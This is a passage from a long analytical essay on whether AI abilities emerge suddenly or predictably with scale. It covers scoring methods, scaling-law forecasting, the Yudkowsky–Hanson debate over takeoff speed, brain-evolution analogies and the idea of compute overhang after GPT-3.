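Wei replied to the Stanford paper in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, defending the strict scores. He argued that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but it is still wrong, and any rule for giving it partial credit would be arbitrary.

Strict marking often matches what people need. A password with one wrong character doesn't work, and a program with one wrong symbol may not run. The underlying improvement is steady, but the results still change abruptly.

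Measuring accuracy per symbol could make a sudden gain easier to foresee. If testers can measure it, they can extend that smooth curve and convert the forecast into a strict score, which counts an answer only if every symbol is right. Suppose ten times the compute has raised accuracy per symbol from 60% to 80%, halving the error. If the next tenfold increase halves the error again, accuracy per symbol will reach 90%, and the strict score on ten symbols will rise from 11% to 35%. A forecaster who saw only the earlier strict scores, 0.6% and 11%, would find that rise much harder to predict.

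Wei agreed that such a forecast would be very valuable but said in 2023 that he had seen no substantial evidence that anyone could make one. Even with the smoother measures in its work, his own group had not been able to predict the jumps from small models. By contrast, he noted, OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's loss from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. He thought some abilities could not be predicted even from models trained with half the compute.

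Another reason not to ignore a low strict score is that someone who can easily check answers can keep trying until one is right. A model that gets each of ten symbols right half the time needs about 700 independent attempts for an even chance of one fully correct answer. On an ordinary test, this model would score zero. When failed attempts do little harm, a useful or dangerous ability can therefore exist well before it shows up on a standard test. When a single failure ruins everything, retrying doesn't help, and the strict score is the right guide.

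### How sudden a sudden rise is

Nearly all these charts plot compute or model size on a logarithmic axis, as charts of loss do. GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition rose from 8% with the 13-billion-parameter model to 80% with the full one. That rise covers a short stretch of such a chart, but the full model took almost 14 times as much compute to train.

On a linear axis, the part of the curve that looks steepest on a logarithmic chart is the shallower one. Accuracy rose by roughly one percentage point per additional billion parameters between about 6 billion and 13 billion, but by less than half a point per billion between 13 billion and 175 billion.

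Wei responded that the bend between 7 billion and 13 billion parameters is still visible on an ordinary axis, and that a logarithmic axis is the right choice because developers enlarge their models by large factors. Each of PaLM's two larger versions had about eight times as many parameters as the next smaller one.

A developer who needs 14 times the compute has to raise the money and find the chips, so no one would make the leap by accident. How much warning there is depends more on how long the increase takes. If the compute in the largest training runs grows tenfold a year, a 14-fold increase takes about fourteen months. But as Harris had pointed out, developers don't train a model at every point along the way.

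Critics of emergence also argue that any rise would look smooth if enough models were tested. Wei agreed in theory but replied that a flat line followed by a rise is still notable, because nobody could tell from the flat part when the rise would begin.

### Smooth curves from many models

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used about 100 existing models to fill in the gaps between sizes, which costs less than training new ones. A single model family usually has only three to five sizes, and different families can't simply be put on one chart because they differ in how much ability they get from the same compute.

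Their solution was to replace compute with a measure of general ability. They collected scores on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming for 77 models from 21 families. One weighted average of these scores accounted for nearly 80% of the differences between models, and three such averages together accounted for about 97%. Within each family, the main average rose almost in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. The researchers then fitted an S-shaped curve linking general ability to performance on a harder task:

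accuracy = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a + bS))

S is general ability (one number here, though the method can use several), and a and b are constants for the task. Each equal increase in S multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor. If that factor is 3 and accuracy starts at 1%, it rises to 3%, 8%, 21%, 45%, 71% and then 88%. Somebody with a model at every step would see accuracy accelerate steadily and then level off, but if they had models only at the first and sixth steps, they would see it jump from 1% to 71%, and the ability would seem to appear from nothing.

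Several tasks that had looked emergent followed such curves. Ruan and colleagues predicted the scores of stronger models using only models weaker than the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. They also used models weaker than GPT-3.5 to predict how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, carrying out tasks with many steps.

This is the best evidence against the view that emergent abilities are unpredictable in principle, and it answers part of Wei's challenge. But the method requires a test for the ability and enough early successes, or near misses, to locate the start of the curve. In the weaker models, the difference between an ability that will rise soon and one that won't may be only a percentage point or two, which is easily lost in noise.

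### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

Some of the same Stanford researchers later found that their 2023 explanation was incomplete. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues tested five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. They followed the calculation from the loss to the final score one step at a time to find where predictability disappears.

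Multiple-choice scoring leaves out most of the continuations to which a language model assigns some probability, because they are not among the listed options. The invented example below shows how this can go wrong.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct option | 2% | 4% |
| Probability of the most tempting wrong option | 1% | 5% |
| Probability of the other two options together | 1% | 1% |
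| Correct option's share of the four | 50% | 40% |
| Mark | Right | Wrong |

The larger model assigns the correct answer twice the probability that the smaller one did, which lowers its loss on that answer by one bit. It is still marked wrong because the probability of a wrong answer has risen even more. Predicting whether a model will be marked right therefore requires forecasting how the probabilities of the wrong answers will change, which ordinary scaling laws don't do.

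The researchers measured how closely the result on each question followed compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the probability of the correct answer correlated with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. When they divided that probability by the total probability of the available options, the share of questions above 0.75 fell to 40%. It fell further when they marked each answer simply as right or wrong.

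The Brier score is continuous, but it did hardly any better than the correct option's share. This qualifies the 2023 argument, in which switching to the Brier score made LaMDA's jumps disappear. A continuous measure can remove an artificial jump without making individual results predictable. But the 2024 work concerned single questions, and averages over a whole test are often much steadier.

### Different results from the same training

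Nearly all the studies so far used only one model of each size, so they couldn't separate the effect of size from chance. Zhao and colleagues trained small models hundreds of times with the same settings, changing only the random numbers that set the starting parameters and the order of the data.

In one experiment, small Transformers learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, some models almost always failed at the longer sums and others usually succeeded, with few in between. The share of successful models rose gradually with size. Someone who trained only one model at each size would probably see a jump at whichever size happened to succeed first. On a similar counting task, the researchers calculated linearity and breakthroughness for different sets of random numbers. The same training method produced a steady curve with one set and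 an abrupt one with another.

The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues also scored each answer by a continuous measure, the loss on its most difficult symbol, so strict marking does not explain them.

The researchers got a similar result with a realistic test. They replaced parts of the final layers of two sizes of the open language model Qwen2.5 with random numbers, then retrained the models on a mixture of news articles and MMLU questions. When the questions made up a tenth of the mixture, 80 copies of the half-billion-parameter model split into a group that scored near zero and a group that scored at or above the level of guessing. The weaker group had not learned to answer in the required format. Nearly all copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached the higher group. The distribution of MMLU loss across copies also had more than one peak, while that of the ordinary training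 loss had a single smooth one.

In these experiments, a model either has a skill or lacks it, which supports those who take emergence seriously. But the size at which one model first succeeds is weak evidence of how large a model needs to be, because some smaller models trained in the same way would have succeeded too. The smallest successful models were often much smaller than the size at which most copies succeeded.

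All of this evidence comes from small models or partly retrained ones, since nobody can afford to train a leading model hundreds of times. If the results also hold for large models, two companies with the same method and budget could end up with models of different abilities, and one could gain a lead by luck. One model's failure on a test would also be weaker evidence that the next model of the same size will fail.

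### Forecasting abilities before training

Researchers writing in 2025 and 2026 disagree about how well developers can now predict task scores. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reexamines published data on the relation between loss and task performance. The relation closely followed a straight line in only 39% of cases, even after the usual mathematical adjustments. Seemingly harmless changes to the setup could alter the trend completely.

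*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports much better results, based on 130 training experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters, scored on twelve common benchmarks. Earlier methods usually predicted the loss from compute and then the score from the loss. This paper predicts the score directly from compute, and finds that the logarithm of accuracy follows a power law in compute.

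The two results are compatible, because the second comes from a controlled setting in which the ratio of text to parameters stays the same. A company that plans to enlarge its current model without changing much else is in roughly that position. An outsider who compares models from different companies, or tries to predict the effect of a new method, faces conditions closer to those Lourie and colleagues describe.

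Other recent methods use more information. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) predicts performance from both training compute and the amount of text in the prompt, and its predictions held up on other models that differed by a factor of a thousand in compute. Instead of using a fixed formula, Hu and colleagues trained a neural network to forecast scores from a model's earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, its forecasts were off by 2.0 percentage points on average, against 3.6 for S-shaped curves. Part of this accuracy probably comes from tasks whose scores change slowly, which almost any method predicts well, so the average is a poor guide to how well the network forecasts rare sudden jumps.

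Developers also give models much more training after the main training run than they did in 2020. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites recent findings that this later training often brings out abilities the model already had, so models with similar compute can perform very differently. A forecast based only on the compute used for the main run can therefore miss gains from later training.

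All these methods need a test and some scores on it from earlier models, but they have made Wei's 2023 complaint out of date for many standard benchmarks.

### Whether the world gives partial credit

For gradualists, the most useful finding is that small models were often improving while their scores stayed flat. This fits Christiano's expectation that a slightly worse version of anything powerful will come first. But Christiano also argued that the slightly worse version would have almost as large an effect on the world, and smooth improvement in the models doesn't guarantee this. For example, if a task requires ten symbols and one wrong symbol fails the whole answer, a model with 80% accuracy per symbol gets about a third as many answers right as one with 90%.

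How much this matters depends on the work. When a person reviews a draft or corrects a program, a nearly right answer saves most of the effort, so it still has economic value. Christiano's test also concerns world output, which combines very many tasks with different thresholds. Even if each task were automated suddenly, total output could rise gradually if the thresholds were spread out. The 2022 catalogue gives this some support, because abilities appeared in different models at different sizes and many tasks improved smoothly or not at all.

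The catalogue supports Yudkowsky's side less than its length suggests. The abrupt gains were mostly on narrow tests, they typically took several times the compute or more, and none came with a leap in general performance, so the data show nothing like one system suddenly pulling ahead at everything. However, his argument needs only one decisive ability, such as finding a way to make AI research much faster, and an average over thousands of ordinary tasks could not rule that out. If the decisive task requires many steps in a row to go right, with no credit for near misses, success could go from rare to routine between one model and the next.

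The work on scoring suggests how to look for such an ability in advance. Testers can score each step separately, use enough questions to detect a success rate of one in a thousand, and let the model try many times. These methods would have revealed GPT-3's arithmetic early. But they work only for dangers that someone has already imagined and written a test for, which is why Steinhardt wanted thought experiments as well as measurements.

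## Whether success by scale counted against the key-insight picture

In 2008 Yudkowsky expected a key insight to take AI most of the way to general intelligence. GPT-3 seemed to owe its success to scale instead, because OpenAI had spent more money on a two-year-old design. Christiano counted this as evidence for his own view. Yudkowsky agreed up to a point, but thought GPT-3 counted much more heavily against Hanson's view.

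Both readings are possible because people often merged three claims: that general intelligence needs only a few ideas rather than thousands of specialised tools, that progress comes mainly from better ideas rather than more compute, and that one project can use such an idea to leap far ahead of everyone else. A person can accept any of these and reject the rest. For example, if the few necessary ideas are already published, general intelligence may be simple, but progress will depend on compute and nobody will gain much of a lead by being clever.

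### A simple design and a lot of compute

In 2020, Gwern's *The Scaling Hypothesis* argued that intelligence consists of simple neural units and learning algorithms applied to varied experience, at a scale nobody had yet reached. A few early neural network researchers had believed this for decades, but the view was unpopular.

GPT-3 impressed Gwern partly because so little had gone into its design, which dated from early 2018 and had known flaws. OpenAI had kept it mostly because the software already worked. By predicting web text, GPT-3 learned to pick up new tasks from a few examples, an ability many researchers had believed would require a complicated, purpose-built system. Gwern used the phrase "blessings of scale" to describe how problems with simple networks tend to disappear when the networks and their training data become large enough.

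Gwern suggested an explanation, using arithmetic as an example. A network can probably memorise tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general method of addition would take up, so with little training data, memorising is the easier solution. But text from the whole internet contains far too many sums to memorise, so the general method eventually becomes the most compact way to predict them, and training favours it. He thought few-shot learning might arise in the same way, once a model had seen too many slightly different tasks to learn each one separately. He cited a similar result from video games, where programs trained on hundreds of levels did worse on unfamiliar levels, while programs trained on thousands began to cope with them.

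If this is right, one simple method can produce many skills, which is hard to reconcile with Hanson's picture. That would not mean that prediction alone leads to human-level intelligence. Gwern asked whether GPT was part of general AI and answered, "Not the whole picture, but a big part."

Money alone would not have kept rivals from following OpenAI. GPT-3 used only about twice as much compute as OpenAI had estimated for AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from 2017, and Gwern considered it cheap by government standards. But a laboratory can get ahead with a public method while its rivals don't believe in it. Gwern expected few organisations to change course because of GPT-3, let alone start an arms race. He was wrong, and any lead OpenAI had gained from their disbelief did not last.

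### Few ideas or many tools

Before GPT-3 existed, Yudkowsky had already begun to claim that events favoured him over Hanson. AlphaGo Zero learned Go entirely by playing against itself and reached a superhuman level in three days. It used a single network, whereas earlier versions of the program had started from human games and used one network to suggest moves and another to judge positions.

In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky argued that AlphaGo Zero's success was the reverse of what Hanson's view implied. As he understood it, Hanson thought an AI would need a lot of accumulated human knowledge, and a single laboratory would depend on components from many other firms. Yet AlphaGo Zero played better than its predecessors without centuries of human Go knowledge, and it had fewer parts. Go programs had also gone from never seriously threatening a professional to far surpassing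 the best humans in about two years, without any self-improvement. Yudkowsky granted that Go is a closed world in which a program can generate its own experience. He also said he would not have predicted AlphaGo, because reality was more extreme than his own side of the debate.

Hanson replied that computer science has always had a few simple, general tools, such as sorting algorithms and linear regression, that beat humans at narrow tasks. He accepted AlphaGo Zero as another such tool. But programmers solve most problems by combining simple tools in complicated ways, and he thought the details of the combination usually mattered more than the architecture. He therefore saw one more tool as weak evidence about whether a small set of them would ever be enough. He said the complexity of the most broadly capable systems would be better evidence, even if those systems were still far below human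 level.

GPT-3 comes much closer to that test than a Go program does, and it counts against Hanson by his own standard. A single network with a single training goal could translate, answer general knowledge questions and do some arithmetic. One reader who leaned towards Hanson in 2017 had said he would move towards Yudkowsky if AI systems kept gaining ability without becoming more complex. GPT-2 and GPT-3 fit that description well.

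When Ngo and Yudkowsky talked in September 2021, Yudkowsky said that reality was "far to the Eliezer side of Eliezer", since GPT-3 had a simpler design than the systems he had described to Hanson and generalized more widely. He also admitted, in a discussion that Bensinger, Tallinn and Yudkowsky published, that deep learning had scaled and generalized much faster and earlier than he had argued in 2008. He counted this as an error in his picture, but one that should make people more worried about a sudden takeoff. Ngo agreed that GPT-3 was evidence for Yudkowsky's view over Hanson's. He also saw it as evidence against Yudkowsky's belief that strong reasoning comes with the pursuit of goals, since GPT-3 could reason a little and hardly seemed to pursue anything.

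GPT-3 was simpler than even Yudkowsky expected a general system to be, so on that question reality went further in his direction. But what was new about it was mostly hardware, which counted against his view that ideas matter more than compute.

Hanson returned to the subject in *Foom Update* in May 2022. He agreed that recent systems did impressively well on a wide range of tasks with fairly simple architectures. He thought architecture substantially influenced their performance, though not obviously more than in earlier AI. But he considered them only weak evidence about much more advanced AI, which he still thought was a long way off. He also pointed out that the best systems were not much better than the second and third best, which he saw as a weak reason to doubt that one system would pull far ahead. In *ai risk again*, written in March 2023 after the release of ChatGPT, he added that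 even a text predictor with human-level performance would not be enough for a rapid takeoff unless it was also very good at designing and testing new kinds of AI system.

Neither post defends the idea that broad ability requires many separate tools. Hanson had shifted to defending the claim that no single project would leap ahead, and GPT-3 was little evidence against that.

### An invention or an industry

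Christiano made a more general argument against a lone leader in a September 2021 conversation with Yudkowsky and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, which funded work on AI safety. He thought that new inventions rarely have a large effect straight away. The Wright brothers' aeroplane needed years of improvement before it mattered much, and by then many people were working on aeroplanes. He also thought that as more people and money enter a field, each idea makes less difference and overall progress becomes easier to predict. He described deep learning as "an absolutely stereotypical industry", in which a new idea was increasingly worth no more than a modest increase in model size.

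Christiano gave the Transformer as an example, guessing that the older LSTM design, with continued small fixes, would lag behind it by a factor of about three. If that factor is measured in compute, and compute grows tenfold a year, the Transformer's advantage equaled less than six months of growth. The guess relied on a comparison by Kaplan and colleagues, whose models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, so the gap could be wider at the size of GPT-3. Yudkowsky asked whether the two designs converged at larger scales, and Christiano did not claim that they did.

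Christiano also saw no sign of a missing idea in GPT-3 itself, writing in 2021 that he didn't feel it lacked a "core of generality". Yudkowsky believed that general intelligence has such a core, and that a system that acquires it becomes capable of many things at once. Christiano expected systems like GPT-3 to reach human level gradually. He thought larger models, known training methods and simple ways of using extra compute while answering would be enough for steady improvement in reasoning, learning new skills and automating research. He called this a subjective impression, and it is better read as a description of their disagreement than as an argument.

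Go was an awkward case for Christiano. He estimated that AlphaGo Zero and its successor, AlphaZero, were about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012 on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year, so DeepMind had made 16 years of progress in about five. Allowing for better hardware and a rating method that overstated the gains, Christiano first reduced the lead over the earlier trend to seven to nine years. He then settled on a best guess of about ten years, which just reaches AI Impacts' threshold for a discontinuity.

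His explanation was that very few people had worked on Go before DeepMind spent heavily on it. Large jumps happen in neglected areas, he argued, and areas usually stay neglected because success there isn't worth much. Translation, image recognition and self-driving cars had attracted far more investment, and he saw only slow, difficult progress in all three.

Yudkowsky suspected that people who like smooth graphs can always find an industry that has one. He also doubted that a nearly finished version of an important invention would be valuable. He argued that someone with 95% of the technology for a self-replicating artificial bacterium has not achieved even 10% of the bacterium's effect. Similarly, he thought GPT-3 had few applications because it was "not quite right and not quite complete", while Christiano thought the main reason was that it was still too stupid.

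The commercial history of language models fits Christiano's view better here. Companies found many uses for models that still made frequent mistakes, and the money they earned and raised attracted more competitors. But his argument is about how inventions usually develop, so it makes a sudden lead by one laboratory less likely but does not rule out a neglected area of AI research like Go.

### Why Yudkowsky thought more layers would not be enough

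Ngo asked Yudkowsky whether GPT-3 was evidence for Christiano's view over his own. In a part of the exchange that the two published separately, Yudkowsky answered that it was "some evidence for the Dario viewpoint", which seemed close to Christiano's. Dario Amodei had led research at OpenAI while it developed GPT-3, and later co-founded Anthropic. Yudkowsky credited Amodei with having more or less predicted the result. He was less willing to credit Christiano, since anyone can say afterwards that they were not surprised. Ngo, however, remembered Christiano being optimistic about language models in the summer of 2018.

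Later that month, in *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress* (2021), Yudkowsky called GPT-3 "noticeable evidence" for both Amodei's and Christiano's views. But he warned that someone who bets on trends continuing wins a little most of the time and loses a lot when a trend breaks. If GPT-4 turned out to be unimpressive, he said, the scaling view would lose more support than GPT-3 had given it. He would not have been very surprised if GPT-4 scored well on benchmarks but seemed hardly any smarter in conversation. The researcher Carl Shulman expected people's impressions to keep improving along with the scores, as they did with GPT-4.

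Despite his concession, Yudkowsky did not believe that developers could reach human-level performance just by enlarging GPT-3 to 300 trillion parameters, about 1,700 times its size, and training it on 10 trillion samples. Those figures came from an Open Philanthropy forecast that used the human brain as a guide. He thought the comparison was unsound because nobody would estimate a computer's electricity needs from a brain's energy use, and he expected computation to be just as different.

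He also thought GPT-3 relied on a huge number of memorised, shallow patterns, whereas humans reuse the same deep ways of solving problems for everything from chipping handaxes to proving theorems. He suspected that "Stack More Layers", his name for making the same kind of network bigger, would not produce those deeper patterns by itself. On this view, GPT-3 could have superhuman breadth but less depth than even a fairly unintelligent person.

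Ngo suggested testing this by giving people at the 10th percentile of intelligence an economics textbook for a month, then comparing their answers to simple questions with GPT-3's. Yudkowsky objected that the comparison would be unfair because GPT-3 had not learned from textbooks. He would not have been impressed even by a future model that could hold its own in a debate with an economics professor, if it was repeating arguments from the internet. He wanted to see a model do real science, or invent the handaxe without ever having encountered one. Ngo thought this position was reasonable but made it harder to find a test on which they disagreed.

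Yudkowsky said he had specific ideas about what was missing but would not reveal them, because publishing correct ideas could speed up dangerous AI and wrong ones would be no use as an argument. That may be a responsible policy, but it leaves other people with only GPT-3's weaknesses as a reason to believe in the missing ingredient, and later models overcame many of those weaknesses. Language models have since done original mathematics, which meets his standard in at least one science, but by then developers had added a good deal to GPT-3's training method.

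### If humans are scaled-up chimpanzees

Both sides also looked for evidence in the evolution of the brain. If humans are cleverer than chimpanzees mainly because they have larger brains, then evolution reached general intelligence by enlarging an existing design, and AI developers might do the same. Yudkowsky accepted that this would matter, and told Cotra that intelligence would be less frightening if evolution had kept adding more of the same and got predictably more in return.

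Yudkowsky did not think we live in that world, because elephants have brains several times heavier than ours. If size were enough, elephants should have become highly intelligent before humans did. They already had large heads, and extra connections between neurons would have used a smaller share of their energy. Large dinosaurs had the same advantage much earlier. He concluded that human ancestors must have had better algorithms, which made each additional neuron more useful.

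Cotra questioned whether evolution had selected strongly for intelligence. If intelligence did little to help most animals survive, which she thought possible, brain size could be the main factor in intelligence and still take millions of years to increase. Christiano added that elephants need large brains to operate large bodies. He also pointed to birds, which are clever for their size and use little energy on their brains. Mammals could have benefited from brains like that but never evolved them, so evolution won't necessarily produce a better brain just because one is possible. He thought primates had only narrowly beaten birds to high intelligence, and that elephants might have reached it within another 100 million years or less.

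The disagreement then narrowed. Yudkowsky said that he was most confident about improvements between dinosaurs and early primates, and that about 95% of them should already have been present in the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees. He still expected many later changes to brain circuits. Christiano said that by "size" he might also mean the small improvements that usually accompany it. They still disagreed considerably about chimpanzees. Christiano extrapolated the relation between brain size and intelligence among people down to the size of a chimpanzee's brain, and got about four standard deviations below the human average, or an IQ of 40. He thought that was roughly right for a chimpanzee. Yudkowsky replied that people with an IQ of 40 mostly have damaged brains, not small ones, so the comparison might not mean much.

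Shulman had looked into the elephant problem years earlier, because it had worried him too. He began by comparing the benefits of intelligence with the energy a brain uses. Among people, IQ correlates at perhaps 0.6 with success as a scientist or doctor, but only about 0.2 with success in simple manual work. If the figure for an elephant is 0.05 to 0.1, it benefits 4 to 10 times less from intelligence. But an elephant weighs about 40 times as much as a person. Since an animal's energy use grows roughly as the two-thirds or three-quarters power of its weight, a brain of a given size uses a 12 to 16 times smaller share of the elephant's energy. The benefit falls by somewhat less than the energy share does, so Yudkowsky's objection keeps some of its force.

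The number and location of neurons explain more. According to Shulman, an elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person, but 98% of them are in the cerebellum, which seems to handle fine control of movement, including the trunk. The human cerebral cortex has three times as many neurons as the elephant's, with half the mass. Primates also pack neurons more efficiently than most mammals as their brains grow:

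| | Brain mass grows with neuron count n as | Extra mass for ten times the neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Rodents | n^1.6 | about 40 times |
| Primates | n^1.1 | about 13 times |

Elephants are therefore a poor counterexample to scaling if the number of neurons in the cortex is what matters. But the same evidence suggests that a change in design came before the growth and made it feasible. Shulman regarded the change as an improvement in hardware, not in algorithms.

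Brain size also explains only a small part of the variation in mental ability among people. Shulman put the correlation at 0.3 to 0.4, which accounts for about 9% to 16% of the variation. He leaned towards a comparison with machine learning, in which model size, experience and the rewards used in training all matter a great deal. He thought the biological evidence was compatible with this view but did not prove it. Christiano agreed, but he had already heard some of Shulman's arguments, so his agreement is not independent support.

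Cotra asked what this implied for AI. If evolution's important innovation came before the primates, she saw no reason to assume that AI's equivalent was still to come. It might have been the invention of neural networks, or of backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how to adjust them during training. Her question shows the weakness of the analogy, because even if biology shows that a good design has to come before growth is useful, it can't show whether the Transformer is already such a design.

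Even if AI progress came from scale alone, takeoff would not necessarily be slow, because a roughly threefold increase in brain size preceded an enormous change in what our ancestors could do. Ngo attributed much of that change to culture, which developed suddenly because our ancestors had no other intelligent species to learn it from. He expected fewer sudden thresholds in the impact of AI, because humans would make up for whatever AI systems still lacked.

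### Scoring the 2008 debate

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023) reviewed the book of the debate claim by claim and compared its incidental predictions with what happened over the following 15 years. It concluded that Hanson had probably done a little better. The table gives its main verdicts.

| Disputed claim | Who came out ahead |
|---|---|
| Cyc, the hand-built database of facts, is a promising approach | Yudkowsky, who denied it |
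| AI will arrive before software copies of human brains | Yudkowsky, by a little |
| AI systems will be able to share what they have learned | Hanson |
| Improvements in one AI project will help others | Hanson |
| Algorithms matter much more than compute | Hanson, who denied it |
| AI will need a large body of human knowledge | Unclear, leaning towards Hanson |

Yudkowsky's record was worst on compute. He had estimated that a roughly human-level mind could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even from 1996. Anyone who believed him would have been very surprised that most major advances from 2012 to 2020 depended on using far more hardware. Yudkowsky told Ngo that researchers needed the extra hardware because of their own limitations, not because of a basic fact about computer science. He may be right about what is possible in principle, but a forecast of AI progress has to account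 for the limitations of actual researchers.

The review also questioned whether Yudkowsky had predicted GPT-3's generality. He remembered telling Hanson that humans design cars without a special part of the brain for it, but the review reported finding no such argument in the book. It did find him saying that human-level AI would be able to do many different jobs, but that claim is about the system's breadth, not its simplicity. He had also expected a small number of insights, perhaps about ten, to separate the AI of the time from human-level AI. In the review's assessment, progress since then looked more like hundreds of small improvements, which is how OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had described the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

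Readers disputed several verdicts. Two of them thought Yudkowsky should have won on sharing, because developers can't simply transfer what one language model has learned to another and usually train new models from scratch. One of the two proposed a simpler score, which gave Yudkowsky a clear win for expecting very general designs and an earlier arrival of advanced AI, and Hanson a clear win for stressing compute, heavy investment and large projects that sell their products to the world.

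That seems a better summary than the tally, which depends on which predictions one counts and how one weights them. It also separates claims that people interpreting GPT-3 tended to merge. Yudkowsky was closer to the truth about how few specialised parts a general system needs, while Hanson was closer about what it takes to build one. Hanson's successes matter more for takeoff speed, because a project that needs enormous investment and uses methods its rivals can copy will find it hard to get far ahead unnoticed.

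### How much came from compute and how much from better methods

Researchers often measure progress in methods by the drop in compute needed to match an earlier result. Shulman cited an OpenAI estimate that the compute needed for a given accuracy in image recognition had halved about every 16 months. Yudkowsky used such figures to imagine a GPT-4 two years after GPT-3, with a training budget of $120 million instead of $12 million. The larger budget would buy ten times the compute, and two years of better methods would multiply its effect by about 2.8, for a combined increase of nearly 30 times. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for about 70% of that increase.

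Yudkowsky expected methods to matter more as AI approached human level. He guessed that doubling the world's hardware might bring general AI forward by only about three months, whereas Christiano guessed about a year. The image recognition estimate favours Christiano's guess, since better methods took 16 months to achieve as much as one doubling of compute. But it measures how much less compute newer methods need to repeat an old result, and Yudkowsky was mostly interested in methods that make something possible for the first time.

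There may also be no single correct way to divide the credit between compute and algorithms. Suppose an old method scores 20% on a test with a small compute budget and 30% with a large one, while a new method scores 20% and 60%. More compute alone adds 10 points and the new method alone adds nothing, but together they add 40, so 30 points come from the combination. One reader of the 2023 review described language models similarly, saying that a large minimum amount of compute was necessary for anything to work, but that most of the innovation was in algorithms.

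Reasoning training is the most important recent example. Since 2024, developers have trained language models to work through problems at length before answering, by rewarding correct solutions in areas such as mathematics and programming. The method produced large gains on difficult problems, and it uses extra compute both in training and each time the model answers. The underlying network is usually still a Transformer.

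Yudkowsky can fairly say that predicting text with ever larger models was not the whole answer. In 2021 he told Christiano that if GPT-type systems stalled and needed a new architecture, he would see that as evidence for his view of human evolution. Christiano objected that OpenAI had already made small changes between GPT-2 and GPT-3. Yudkowsky said such adjustments did not count, though the Transformer had, and he would not say where the line was because he did not want to help anyone find the next big idea. Reasoning training changed how models learn, not their basic architecture, so it doesn't clearly meet his condition. It fits better with Christiano's expectation that larger models, known training methods and more compute at the time of answering would keep improving reasoning. Where later training only brings out abilities a model already had, some of the credit belongs to the scale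 of the original training.

Shulman had said he would be convinced Yudkowsky was right if he saw a huge, sudden improvement in automated programming or in solving problems from the Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition for university students. The improvement would have to come from one group's discovery, not from more resources, and have a much larger effect than advances like the Transformer. Yudkowsky agreed that such jumps were more likely on his view, though he did not predict them within three years. Reasoning training is the closest thing to such a jump so far, since it improved the abilities Shulman had mentioned. But it also used more compute, and it did not remain with one group. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, and described how it had trained the model.

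## Where a jump could still come from if loss is smooth

A scaling law describes how loss changes with compute under one method of training. A sudden gain is therefore still possible if somebody abruptly spends much more or finds a method that gets more from the same compute. A small improvement could also matter a great deal in practice, or AI could start to speed up its own development. People raised these possibilities in 2020 and 2021, in some cases because scaling had worked.

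### Money that nobody had spent

In July 2020, two months after GPT-3 appeared, the machine learning researcher Andy Jones argued in *Are We in an AI Overhang?* that developers could already build a system orders of magnitude more powerful than GPT-3. He used "overhang" to mean a period in which people can build transformative AI but haven't realised it. He expected GPT-3 to trigger projects 100 times larger at companies such as Google and Facebook within months.

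He argued mostly from costs and budgets. GPT-3 had cost about $5 million in compute and perhaps another $10 million in labour. Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent roughly $20 billion a year on research and another $20 billion on buildings and equipment, so any of them could afford $1 billion for a model 100 times larger. Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, was raising $2 billion at a time for a product much further from the market. Compute could also get cheaper. The $5 million estimate assumed about $1,000 per petaflop/s-day, but the best-value chips could in principle supply one for about $25.

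Jones also listed obstacles. GPT-3 needed chips worth about 1% of what Nvidia sold to data centres in a quarter, so a model 100 times larger would have taken about a full quarter's sales. If several companies had tried to build one at once, they would have run out of chips. Connecting hundreds of thousands of chips is also much harder than connecting 500. Kaplan and colleagues expected their formulas to fail at about three times GPT-3's compute, so nobody could be sure how much the extra spending would improve a model's abilities.

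This overhang differs from the one Yudkowsky described in 2008, when he thought the hardware existed but a theory of intelligence was missing. Jones thought the theory was good enough and only the spending was missing. Scaling laws made that argument possible because companies could use them to estimate roughly how much a lower loss would cost.

### Why other laboratories waited

Google had invented the Transformer and had far more money than OpenAI, so it was odd that it had not already built something like GPT-3. In the comments under *Are we in an AI overhang?*, Gwern suggested that Google Brain and DeepMind, Google's two AI groups, did not share the belief in scaling held by OpenAI's leaders. He thought Google Brain was too focused on practical, short-term work. DeepMind, in his view, expected to have to reproduce the human brain module by module, so it would spend money scaling up a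 design for a particular problem but would not commit all its resources to one simple network.

The cold reception of GPT-3 fits this explanation. Gwern recalled that OpenAI had released it to remarkably little interest from researchers. Two years later, he wrote that many had thought it absurd to train a model over 100 times larger than GPT-2 for moderate gains on benchmarks. Gwern had taken the other side and was writing from memory, and he could only guess at what Google's managers believed. But if he was right, the overhang existed because people thought larger models weren't worth training, and that opinion could change faster than budgets or factories could.

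Things moved more slowly than Jones had feared. Nine months after his post, nobody had announced a model trained with anything close to 100 times GPT-3's compute. Jones called the post "shrill" and said he had been wrong to treat his own strong reaction to GPT-3 as typical. He still believed that companies could afford vastly larger projects, but persuading the people who controlled the money had been much harder than he expected. By 2022, Gwern reported that both Google groups had moved enormously towards scaling. Google's PaLM, from April that year, used about eight times as much compute as GPT-3, a little under threefold growth a year.

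### Whether heavy investment removes the slack

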